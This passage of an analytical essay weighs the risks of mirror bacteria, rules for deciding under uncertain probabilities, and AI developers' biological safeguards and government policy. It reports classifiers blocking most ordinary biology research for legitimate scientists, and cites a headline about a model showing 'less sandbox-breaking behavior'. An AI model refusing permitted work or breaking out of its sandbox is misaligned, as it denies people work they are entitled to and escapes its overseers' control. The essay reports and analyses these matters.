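There has been no laboratory demonstration of mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each, so their amino acids are left-handed and their sugars right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed, and someone would have to build it. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one, because it proceeds in small steps and cannot flip all of an organism's molecules at once.

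In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of natural biological molecules. Their argument, detailed in a 299-page technical report, is that biological defences recognise their targets by shape, and mirror molecules would not fit them properly. Human, animal and plant immune systems evolved to deal with natural bacteria, as did phages and the other predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might therefore cause life-threatening infections in many species and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Few existing antibiotics would work against it, and no vaccine would exist. WHO thinks that scientists could, with great difficulty, develop new treatments for people, but that protecting every affected species and the wider environment would probably be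 impossible.

Some steps in this argument have more support than others. Chemists have made mirror molecules for decades, and experiments show that the body breaks them down slowly and that they tend not to provoke an immune reaction. Extending these results from single molecules to a whole living cell is an inference. The claim that such a cell would find enough food and then spread is a further inference, because scientists have never observed anything comparable.

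Giving each step a probability makes the disagreement explicit. With invented probabilities of 90% that a mirror bacterium would evade immune defences, 40% that it could then grow well outside a laboratory, and 25% that it would go on to spread beyond control, the chance of a catastrophe would be 9% if somebody made and released one. Nobody has data to correct these numbers, so another reader could defend a figure many times higher or lower. As with Righetti's model, the estimates are useful mainly for identifying which step people disagree about. They also separate how dangerous the organism would be from how likely anyone is to make it, which depends more on human decisions than on biology.

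Most of the scientific doubt concerns the later steps. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would start with a metabolic disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. Researchers who warn against mirror life accept this, but argue that a sufficiently robust bacterium might survive and even thrive. According to the news site kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government science advisers have pointed out that the reversed structure could hinder infection as well as help it. The molecules that some bacteria use to attack a host's cells also depend on a matching shape, so a mirror bacterium would make a poor specialised pathogen. However, some ordinary bacteria cause serious illness simply by growing unchecked in patients whose immune systems have failed.

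Another objection is that public narratives can run ahead of the science. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, discussed mirror biology as an example. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that he prefers a few clear, narrow prohibitions to sweeping rules that try to anticipate every danger. This is compatible with the 2024 warning, which said that work on mirror molecules for medicine should continue.

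Scientists can test some of the steps without making the organism, for example by studying how immune cells respond to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. The 2024 group called for such research, provided it brings nobody closer to a living mirror cell. But no such experiment can fully settle whether a complete mirror bacterium would thrive in the wild. The group put the burden of proof on those who would make one, asking for "compelling evidence" that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers, partly because a release might be irreversible. This burden is easier to accept because mirror bacteria have no obvious benefit. WHO sees few uses for them beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, and expects that chemical methods can supply the mirror molecules medicine needs.

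Several of the people who signed the warning had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field, and changed their minds while working on the analysis. Because they were arguing against their own research plans, they had less reason than most to exaggerate the danger. Official funders have also become more cautious. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019 related to designing and building mirror cells. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have since ruled out paying for work to create mirror life, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

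Scientific bodies have mostly endorsed the warning. In a brief that the United Nations University summarises, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board considers the risks of mirror molecules low but calls those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". WHO says catastrophic harm is plausible. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) treats prevention as the goal. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the science, the risks and possible controls.

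This agreement is some evidence for the warning, since these bodies could have found a fatal flaw and did not. But they largely discuss the same 2024 analysis, so their conclusions are not independent. The National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which scientists who issued the warning now organise meetings. The most informative contribution would be a detailed attempt by outside specialists in metabolism or infection to refute the argument.

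Forecasts of when anyone could build a mirror bacterium are also uncertain. The 2024 group estimated that it was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. WHO gave the same "at least a decade" estimate 14 months later, in February 2026, which, taken literally, moves the earliest date from the end of 2034 to early 2036. Kalra and colleagues report estimates of "the next few decades". BBC Science Focus quotes the UN board's March 2026 finding that the ability to develop mirror life is growing and that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts, including mirror enzymes. None of these estimates includes how much AI might shorten the work.

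## Rules for deciding when the probabilities are unreliable

Developers and governments have to choose safeguards before anyone can say how likely a new biological threat is. Economists, lawyers and policy analysts have proposed several rules for such choices. The rules often lead to the same choice, but they can lead to opposite ones when a harm would be very large and its probability is small and poorly known.

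The rules can recommend different choices, as an invented example shows. A developer could apply a safeguard for a year and lose 5 units of value from research that it prevents. If somebody uses a suspected threat pathway that year, the harm is 1,000 units without the safeguard and 200 with it.

### Expected value

An analyst compares options by expected value by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The safeguard prevents 800 units of harm if the pathway is real, so at a probability *p* it prevents 800*p* units on average. This exceeds its cost of 5 only if *p* is above 0.625%.

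Central estimates from the models and panels described earlier run from about 0.1% to 1.5% a year, depending on what they assume about AI. The safeguard costs 5 units and prevents 0.8 units of harm at the bottom of that range and 12 at the top, so the rule gives no clear answer. The rule can still work with an uncertain probability when the whole range falls on one side of the break-even point. If the safeguard cost 50 units, the break-even probability would rise to 6.25%, and the developer could reject the safeguard without settling which estimate is right.

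Critics object that the rule needs a single probability when the evidence supports only a range. Defenders reply that people can average the probabilities in that range, weighting each by how likely they think it is. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 1.5% equally likely should use 0.8%, which favours the safeguard by 1.4 units. The arithmetic is correct, but the weights are also guesses. Someone who gives the lower figure a 70% weight gets an average of 0.52% and rejects the safeguard.

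### Precautionary principles

Precautionary principles are about how much proof a government needs before it acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement of 1998, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, goes further and calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect.

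Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty doesn't justify delaying a cost-effective safeguard. That doesn't settle the example, because whether the safeguard is cost-effective at 5 units depends on the disputed probability. The Wingspread version supports the safeguard equally at a cost of 5, 50 or 500 units.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls strong versions of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. He doesn't object to weaker versions, and in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) he treats the Rio Declaration's wording as sensible.

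Safeguards in biology carry their own risks. The developers of the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 had planned to block the use of its online service to design certain viral sequences. According to a National Academies committee, the restriction initially shut out expert researchers who wanted to design an mpox vaccine and who waited several weeks for access. The committee also warns that a model trained without data on harmful agents may be worse at designing vaccines.

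Suppose the safeguard in the example also has a 0.5% chance each year of delaying a vaccine during a natural outbreak, at a cost of 800 units. Its expected cost rises from 5 to 9 units, so it is worth having only if the attack probability is above 1.125%. Approving vaccine researchers quickly would bring that threshold back down, and might do more good than a better estimate of the attack risk.

Sunstein's alternative, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), is to reserve special precautions for worst cases that would be catastrophic. He gives three grounds for it. First, people sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Second, politicians put off precautions whose costs are immediate but whose benefits come much later. Third, risk, where the probabilities are known, differs from uncertainty, where they are not.

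The first two grounds are compatible with expected value, since they are reasons to expect people to calculate badly or act too late. Only the third is a reason to use a different rule. The narrower principle avoids most of the paralysis, because few choices involve a catastrophe on both sides. But it doesn't determine how much to give up, so a developer who accepts it would take the worst case seriously and still not know whether 50 units was too much.

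### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, gives a definite answer without probabilities. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result that was available, given how things turned out. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Loss if the pathway is not real | Loss if it is real | Worst regret |
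|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 1,000 | 795 |
| Safeguard | 5 | 205 | 5 |

If the safeguard costs 5 units, a developer who applies it needlessly has a regret of 5, and one who skips it when it was needed has a regret of 795. If it costs 50, the regrets are 50 and 750, so the rule still favours the safeguard, although expected value now clearly favours skipping it.

The rule favours this safeguard at any cost below 400 units. Somebody who maximised expected value and thought the pathway had a 50% chance of being real would make the same choices. Leaving out the probability therefore has much the same effect as assuming a very high one, and no expert panel has suggested anything near 50%.

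The answer also depends on which scenarios the analyst includes. If the vaccine delay is included, the worst regret from applying the safeguard is 805 units, in a year with a natural outbreak and no attack. That is more than 795, so an analyst following the rule would now reject the safeguard. The result would be the same if the probability of the delay were one in a million instead of 0.5%.

A reasonable reply is to apply the rule to the range of probabilities instead of to bare outcomes. Leaving the vaccine delay aside again, the most the developer could lose on average by applying the safeguard is 4.2 units, if the true probability is 0.1%. The most it could lose by not applying it is 7 units, if the true probability is 1.5%. The rule therefore narrowly favors the safeguard, but at a cost of 50, applying the safeguard is the worse choice at every probability in the range. This version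 avoids the original rule's worst fault, but its result depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the top were 1.1%, the developer would reject the safeguard even at a cost of 5.

### Robust decision making

RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed a similar idea into a fuller method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They designed it for problems where people disagree about how the world works, about the probabilities, or about which outcomes are desirable. They look for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values.

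The analyst lists the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the measures of success and the possible relationships between them. A computer combines these into hundreds to millions of scenarios. The analyst picks a promising policy, searches for scenarios in which it does badly, revises it and searches again. When Lempert and colleagues applied this method to global sustainable development, no fixed policy did well in every scenario. An adaptive policy called Safety Valve did better, and they then looked for the scenarios in which it failed.

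In the example, an analyst might find that the safeguard does badly when the probability is low, and look for a redesign. A lighter version might cost 0.5 units and cut the harm to 600, compared with 200 for the full version. For probabilities between 0.1% and 1.5%, the lighter version's average result ranges from a loss of 0.1 units to a gain of 5.5, while the full version's ranges from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 7. A developer convinced of the 1.5% figure would choose the full version, but one who wanted an acceptable result under every estimate would choose the lighter one.

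The main objection is that the choice of scenarios can reintroduce probabilities without anyone noticing. If a computer spaces its scenarios evenly between 0.1% and 1.5%, the full safeguard pays for itself in about 62% of them. If it spaces them by equal ratios, with as many between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 0.5% and 1%, the share falls to 32%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the threat. Somebody also has to decide what counts as doing "reasonably well".

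Defenders of robust decision making can answer that the method is meant to find weaknesses in a policy, and that counting successful scenarios misuses it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as stress-testing and warns that seeking predictions can itself be dangerous in a fast-changing world. The method is good for improving a safeguard but poorly suited to deciding whether an expensive one is worth buying.

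### When the worst case dominates

All these calculations assumed that the harm could not exceed 1,000 units. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, examined what happens when nobody can set such a limit.

Weitzman argues that extreme events are too rare for any record to show reliably how often they happen, so an analyst has to leave some probability on outcomes far outside experience. The resulting distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. If the damage grows faster than its probability shrinks, the worst outcomes dominate the average. Under certain assumptions about people's aversion to risk, the expected loss then has no upper limit unless the analyst imposes one, a result Weitzman calls the "dismal theorem".

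Suppose, for illustration, that an epidemic that kills 10,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that each tenfold rise in deaths makes an epidemic five times less likely. The smallest epidemics then contribute 100 expected deaths a year, the next size up contributes 200, and the contribution doubles with each further step. For epidemics of up to a billion deaths, the total is 6,300 expected deaths a year. Just over half of that comes from the billion-death case, which has a yearly probability of about one in 300,000. If each step were 20 times less likely instead of five, the contributions would halve each time and the largest cases would hardly affect the total. An analyst could not determine from any historical record which of these is right.

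One objection is that tiny probabilities of vast harm would then determine every choice. If the harm in the safeguard example were a thousand times greater, both with and without the safeguard, a probability of one in 160,000 would justify the cost, and anyone who could describe a worse disaster could justify a higher cost. One of Weitzman's calculations implies that people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. He asked whether the principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and admitted he did not have a full answer.

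Weitzman rejected the usual practice of treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero. He wanted analysts to judge case by case how much they know about the extremes. William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet, though he thought Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions. Corey Dethier argues that the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a political decision.

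Weitzman thought biotechnology less worrying than climate change, using genetically modified crops as his example. He reasoned that evolution has already produced so many combinations of genes that an escaped crop gene is unlikely to outcompete those favored by natural selection. This is a fair argument about crops, but it applies poorly to the threats considered here, because someone designing a weapon would select for harm, and mirror bacteria have never undergone natural selection.

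A workable compromise is to give weight to an extreme outcome only when someone can describe a mechanism for it and other specialists have failed to refute it. The same test applies to the worst outcomes of the safeguard. Mirror bacteria pass this test better than most hypothetical organisms. The compromise will still miss a disaster whose mechanism nobody has thought of.

### What information is worth

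Uncertainty is a reason to do research before deciding, provided the result could change the decision. Suppose the developer who thinks 0.1% and 1.5% equally likely could learn which is right from a year of research. Applying the safeguard every year gains 1.4 units a year on average. Applying it only if the answer is 1.5% has a 50% chance of gaining 7 units a year, or 3.5 on average. The research is therefore worth up to 2.1 units for each year the developer can use the answer.

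If the safeguard cost 50 units, the same research would be worth nothing for this decision. Even at 1.5%, the safeguard would prevent only 12 units of harm, so the developer would reject it whichever answer the research gave. A government choosing which trials to fund could screen them by asking what it would do differently after each possible result.

A developer can apply a safeguard while still researching the risk. At an average gain of 1.4 units a year, the developer does best to apply it during the study and drop it if the study's answer is 0.1%. Waiting without protection is also riskier in biology than in some other fields. Weitzman noted that climate change unfolds slowly enough to leave somewhat more room for learning and correction than biotechnology does.

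### Acts that nobody can undo

The developer in the example can drop a safeguard that proves unnecessary. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, cannot recall downloaded copies or force anyone to keep its safeguards.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) borrows the idea of an option from finance. Sunstein argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later.

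Another invented example shows what such an option can be worth. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring 10 units of benefit, with a 1% chance of leading to 800 units of harm. The expected gain is 2 units, so publishing at once is better than never publishing. But suppose the developer could keep the model behind its own controls for a year, lose 1 unit of benefit, and find out for certain whether the harm would occur. It would then have a 99% chance of publishing and gaining 9 units, which raises the expected gain to about 8.9 units.

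Most of that advantage comes from assuming that the year will settle the question. If the research had only a one in ten chance of exposing a real danger, waiting would yield about 1.8 units, slightly worse than publishing immediately. People who want to delay a release therefore need to say what they expect to learn and by when, because otherwise they are proposing a permanent restriction.

Irreversibility can also count against caution, since patients who die while a treatment is delayed are a permanent loss too. A developer still has reason to hold back a model's weights, because it can release them later but cannot withdraw them once released, and in the meantime it can often provide much of the benefit through a service it controls. Such a service is less useful to outside scientists who need to modify the model itself.

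### Who has to prove what

When evidence is this scarce, the side that bears the burden of proof will usually lose. A developer relying only on the absence of attacks would need about 480 years without one to show, at the usual 95% confidence, that the annual probability is below 0.625%. A regulator who had to show that the probability was above 0.625% could have to wait for the first epidemics.

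There are good reasons to put much of the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, profits from the release and can pay for tests. Weitzman similarly argued that economists who leave extreme outcomes out of their calculations should have to explain why those outcomes don't matter. But nobody can prove that a model is harmless, so Sunstein's complaint about paralysis applies if the standard is proof of safety. A university group offering a free biological AI model may also have no budget for large trials.

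It would be more practical to require developers to show that they looked hard enough for risks. A trial that found no benefit from AI would be weak evidence of safety if, like Active Site's, it would probably have failed to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Regulators could also demand more evidence for an irreversible act than for a release the developer can restrict later. A heavy burden of proof does little harm when applied to mirror bacteria, but it could do a lot if it held back an AI model that helps thousands of biologists.

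### Defences that need no forecast

Some protections work whichever pathway an attacker chooses. A well-fitted respirator filters airborne particles even if no one knows what organism they carry, and good ventilation dilutes them. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable described capacity that reduces the consequences of many threats as "no-regret".

Suppose a stockpile of protective equipment costs 5 units a year and would cut the harm from any severe respiratory epidemic from 1,000 to 700. If natural epidemics of that size have a 2% annual chance, the stockpile prevents 6 units of harm a year from those epidemics alone. That exceeds its cost, so the decision to buy it doesn't depend on the disputed probability of a deliberate attack. Calling the stockpile "no-regret" still slightly overstates the case, because in most years the government will spend 5 units and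 use none of the equipment.

Surveillance can also begin without a named threat. HealthMap, a system that searches news and other public sources for unusual illness, picked up early COVID-19 cases as a cluster of pneumonia of unknown cause, according to the National Academies. But real signals are hard to tell from background biology. The sensors in the US BioWatch programme, which are meant to detect a release of biological agents in cities, have often reacted to naturally occurring microbes, and the false alarms undermined trust in the programme.

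A vaccine has to match its target, but much of the preparation for countermeasures can be general. The leading COVID-19 vaccines used a way of stabilising the virus's spike protein that scientists had spent years working out on a related coronavirus, and regulators authorised the vaccines within a year. Researchers published the structure of the spike six weeks after the virus's genetic sequence was released. The National Academies committee expects that AI could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours. It also points out that defenders have an advantage, because making a single protein, such as a therapeutic antibody, involves far fewer obstacles than turning a designed genome into a working virus.

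Vaccines would still need trials and factories even if they could be designed faster, and existing research would give less of a head start against an organism unlike any known family. Respirators would not protect against contaminated food or crop disease. These defences also limit outbreaks rather than prevent them, so there is still reason to restrict access to dangerous capabilities. But they would remain useful despite most forecasting errors, which is true of few other safeguards.

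### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a specific safeguard if a specific sign of danger appears. People who disagree about how likely a threat is can still agree on what would change their minds. The developer takes on the burden of the safeguard only if the sign appears, and will find the promise harder to abandon under commercial pressure if it was made in public.

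The National Academies recommended a related strategy in 2025, and *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) quotes and defends it. The US Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute would watch for particular datasets, then for the capabilities those data might make possible. For example, if scientists established clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, evaluators would test whether AI models could predict or design that severity. The essay argues that this avoids restricting useful research on speculation, and that the appearance of good training data gives early warning because models cannot acquire the capabilities without such data. But most of the strategy's "then" clauses call for more monitoring or assessment, so somebody would still have to decide which safeguard follows.

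The arrangement works only if people can recognise when a trigger has been met. One of the committee's triggers is an AI model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the Stanford phage study showed that this trigger had been met, since most of the designs failed and phages infect only bacteria. The study's genome models had learned from sequences, so an official watching only for datasets that link sequences to traits would have had no warning.

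The advantage of waiting for signs of danger shrinks quickly when tests miss them. Suppose the annual risk is 1.5% if a dangerous capability exists and 0.1% if it does not, and the two cases are equally likely. A perfect test would let the developer apply the 5-unit safeguard only when needed, for an average gain of 3.5 units a year. A test that detected the capability 40% of the time would yield 1.4 units, the same as applying the safeguard every year without testing, and a test with a lower detection rate would yield less than the permanent safeguard.

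A clear warning sign can also come too late. If evaluators need three months to confirm a capability and engineers then need nine to build the safeguard, the sign has to appear at least a year before the danger does. A safeguard scheduled according to forecasts of when AI would match virologists on a written test would have been years late. Delay is worse when a model's weights have been published, because a later safeguard cannot be added to copies already downloaded.

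Developers can set the threshold for a safeguard well below the dangerous capability and prepare the safeguard in advance, accepting some false alarms. They also need to decide beforehand what happens if the tests are inconclusive. If a developer promises to act unless the tests rule out the danger, it has the burden of proof, whereas a promise to act only on proof of danger leaves that burden on whoever is worried. For a model near the threshold, the choice between these defaults may matter more than where the threshold is set.

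## Safeguards that developers and governments have chosen

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, although the company had no proof that the model could help anyone make a weapon. It had promised to add such protections once a model could give real help to people with basic scientific training. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that, as test results improved, the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 had reached this point.

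OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out long tasks. The company treated the agent as "High" in biology, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and described the decision as a precaution.

### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

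Many tests of biological risk are inconclusive, so a developer's default matters a great deal. In the later Active Site trial, for example, AI's effect on the share of novices who completed the three core tasks lay somewhere between a fall of 9.9 percentage points and a rise of 6.9. A developer that adds safeguards only after proof of danger would add none on this evidence. A developer that adds them unless it can rule out a rise of five points would have to add them, but if its threshold were ten points, it could leave them off.

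A developer that says it "cannot rule out" an effect commits itself to very little until it states how large an effect it means and how sure it would need to be to rule that effect out. Words such as "meaningful" specify neither the size nor the certainty.

The default also affects which studies a developer has reason to fund. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people and saw no sign that Claude helped, but eight people are far too few to rule out even a large effect. A developer that acts only on proof of danger could cite such a result and stop testing, since a larger trial could only produce evidence that would require it to act. If the developer instead has to rule out the danger, it has a reason to pay for a larger trial. Anthropic later co-sponsored a much larger one through the Frontier Model Forum.

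Part of the evidence Anthropic cites for its concern comes from trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made fewer critical mistakes, though Anthropic calls such trials imperfect stand-ins for a real attempt.

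A developer that adopts this rule may find it hard to withdraw the safeguards later, even if they look temporary, because as models improve it will only get harder to rule out that they could help novices. Anthropic considers AI-enabled biological attacks a low-probability, high-impact risk, and its staff disagree about how large that risk is and how well anyone can estimate it.

### Known weapons and new ones

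Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels make much the same distinction.

A developer can keep a novice away from a known weapon by blocking a fairly narrow set of requests. Denying help to a skilled team working on a new one would mean blocking questions across much of advanced biology, because the team's questions would look like ordinary research. Declaring that a model has reached CB-2 could therefore be expensive, which gives a company a reason to delay.

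Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It based this mostly on a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in November about Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to work on a research problem about bacteriophages or rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 people in the phage exercise said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model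 also overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's judgement, since saving time is of limited use to a team whose plan would not work. The time savings are less certain, because graders estimated them rather than measuring them against teams that worked without the model. The blogger agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to state what score would have changed the decision, and doubts that tests like these would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

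Comparing each model with its predecessor can also hide gradual change. Five successive improvements of 10% each look modest individually but compound to 61%. The threshold for new weapons has also changed; Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the update among recent changes to company policy. Anyone comparing judgements from before and after that update has to check whether a difference comes from the model or the threshold.

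Anthropic has also treated doubt differently at the two thresholds. In 2025 it added protections because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help novices. In September 2026 it maintained "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and it did not treat that uncertainty as enough to reach the threshold. Three months earlier, it had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still put broad biological restrictions on the public versions of these models, taking much of the precaution without declaring the threshold crossed. Whether it declared a crossing is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how worried the company was.

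Outsiders have begun to check these judgements. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a SecureBio review of the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which SecureBio calls the first review of its kind. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends more outside involvement, including independent risk assessments and new CB-2 tests developed with third parties. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of was about three months old when Mythos 5.1 came out.

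### What the safeguards do and what they cost

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run separate AI programs, called classifiers, that check the user's messages and the model's answers during a conversation and block those in prohibited categories. Staff look for patterns of misuse and ban accounts. Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the classifiers or the monitoring, so developers also guard the weights, for example by limiting which employees can access them and watching for large data transfers.

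Anthropic adds vetted access for its strongest model. It offers the model to the public as Claude Fable, with strict classifiers, and to approved organisations as Claude Mythos, with looser ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and that users get an answer from Opus 5 instead. Life scientists who want the stronger model can apply through a verification programme.

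These safeguards mostly burden people with no harmful purpose. A biologist who pays for the best model may get an older one for much of the working day, and cannot easily tell which questions will trigger a classifier. Vetting helps established laboratories most, because independent researchers and those at small institutes abroad may find it harder to prove who they are and why they need access. Vetting also establishes identity better than intentions, and the people in Anthropic's five reported biological cases were working scientists.

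Anthropic has responded to complaints about excessive blocking. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1.

Neither figure shows whether the public is more or less safe. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 biology requests, one of them from an attacker, and the developer then adjusts it to block only 150 of them. If the filter has become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, it still stops the attacker. If the developer removed blocks at random, the attacker has an 85% chance of getting through. The number of blocks is the same either way, so outsiders would need to see how the filter handles requests that testers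 know to be dangerous. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's.

OpenAI's latest competition for outsiders offers up to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets past ChatGPT's biological safeguards across many questions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such contests can expose flaws that a company's own staff have missed. An unclaimed prize would be only limited evidence that the safeguards work, since people who plan to use a flaw have no reason to report it.

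### Models that anyone can download

Hardly any of these controls apply to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer cannot monitor requests, ban accounts or make users keep a classifier running. Trained refusals come with the weights, but users can retrain the model to remove them.

A developer of open-weight models therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. It can leave hazardous material out of the training data, as the developers of the genome model Evo 2 did, though others may be able to put some of that knowledge back. It can also test how dangerous a determined user could make the model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, and judged that even this version did not reach "High". This is a better test than checking how often the model refuses, but it covers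 only the training methods OpenAI tried, and people will be able to apply better methods to the same weights later.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes China's AI industry as more open-source than America's and therefore harder to govern through safeguards on models. It also says Chinese developers have been worse at preventing their models from giving dangerous biological information. If so, strict controls on American services would mainly affect people who have no good alternative.

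Controls on closed models can still delay attackers' access to dangerous capabilities. If a downloadable model takes a year to match a closed model's biological ability, safeguards on the closed model keep that ability from most attackers for about a year. The value of this delay depends on whether governments use it to strengthen protections that work whichever model an attacker has. People who favour open weights add that open models also help defensive research, because outside scientists can study and adapt them, and can keep using them if a company changes its terms.

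### How governments have divided the problem

American policy has focused on laboratories and DNA suppliers and has largely let AI developers choose their own safeguards. The Congressional Research Service notes that, apart from the Select Agent Program, the United States has no overarching biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, and that Congress has not passed a law giving regulators broad authority over AI. The European Union has placed duties on AI developers.

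| Measure | Threats covered | What triggers action | Does it depend on lists of known agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies' advice, 2025 | Biological harm that AI models could help design | New kinds of data, then new model capabilities | No |
| Open letter, June 2026 | Misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA | Any order for DNA, RNA or a machine that makes them | Partly, since suppliers would look for "sequences of concern" |
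| US research policy, July 2026 | Agents that research could make more dangerous | A proposal for federal funding | No, reviewers judge the possible consequences |
| US screening policy, November 2026 | Misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA | An order from a federally funded life scientist | Partly, through an official list and an algorithm |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Attacks and accidents that a powerful general-purpose model could enable | Plans to release such a model, or signs that its risk has changed | No |

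The National Academies' advice to watch for particular datasets and capabilities is not binding. The closest American measure is an interagency group that the White House plans to convene to monitor biology and AI, including research done entirely on computers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

### Risky research and designs on a computer

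The monitoring group is part of the policy on high-risk life sciences research that the White House released in July 2026. The policy ends federal funding for certain research abroad and for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the United States, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must assess the risks before the government awards any money. The health department describes the approach as based on possible consequences "rather than a limited list of pathogens", in a summary that Homeland Security News Wire reprints.

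Without a list, the policy can cover an organism that nobody has seen before. But reviewers have to predict from a written proposal how dangerous the result would be, which is hard even for specialists. A list is easier to apply because anyone can check whether a name is on it, while two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same experiment.

The policy applies to scientists who use AI to design an agent and propose to make it, if the agent would meet the definition. Scientists who only develop the software, or use it to design new agents without making them, may continue unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as an organisation in a country the government distrusts.

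There is a good case for limiting the funding ban to physical work. The same models help researchers develop medicines, and many designs would never work in a living organism, so a ban on funding biological software could do a lot of damage to stop designs that are mostly harmless. However, the ban does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a published design may reach someone who can build it without a federal grant.

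Critics disagree about whether the policy goes too far. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes two of them. Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls on such research, said officials could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government intends "to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. Lipsitch's objection is probably more serious for new threats, because a policy without a list depends heavily on how reviewers apply its definitions.

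### From voluntary to compulsory DNA screening

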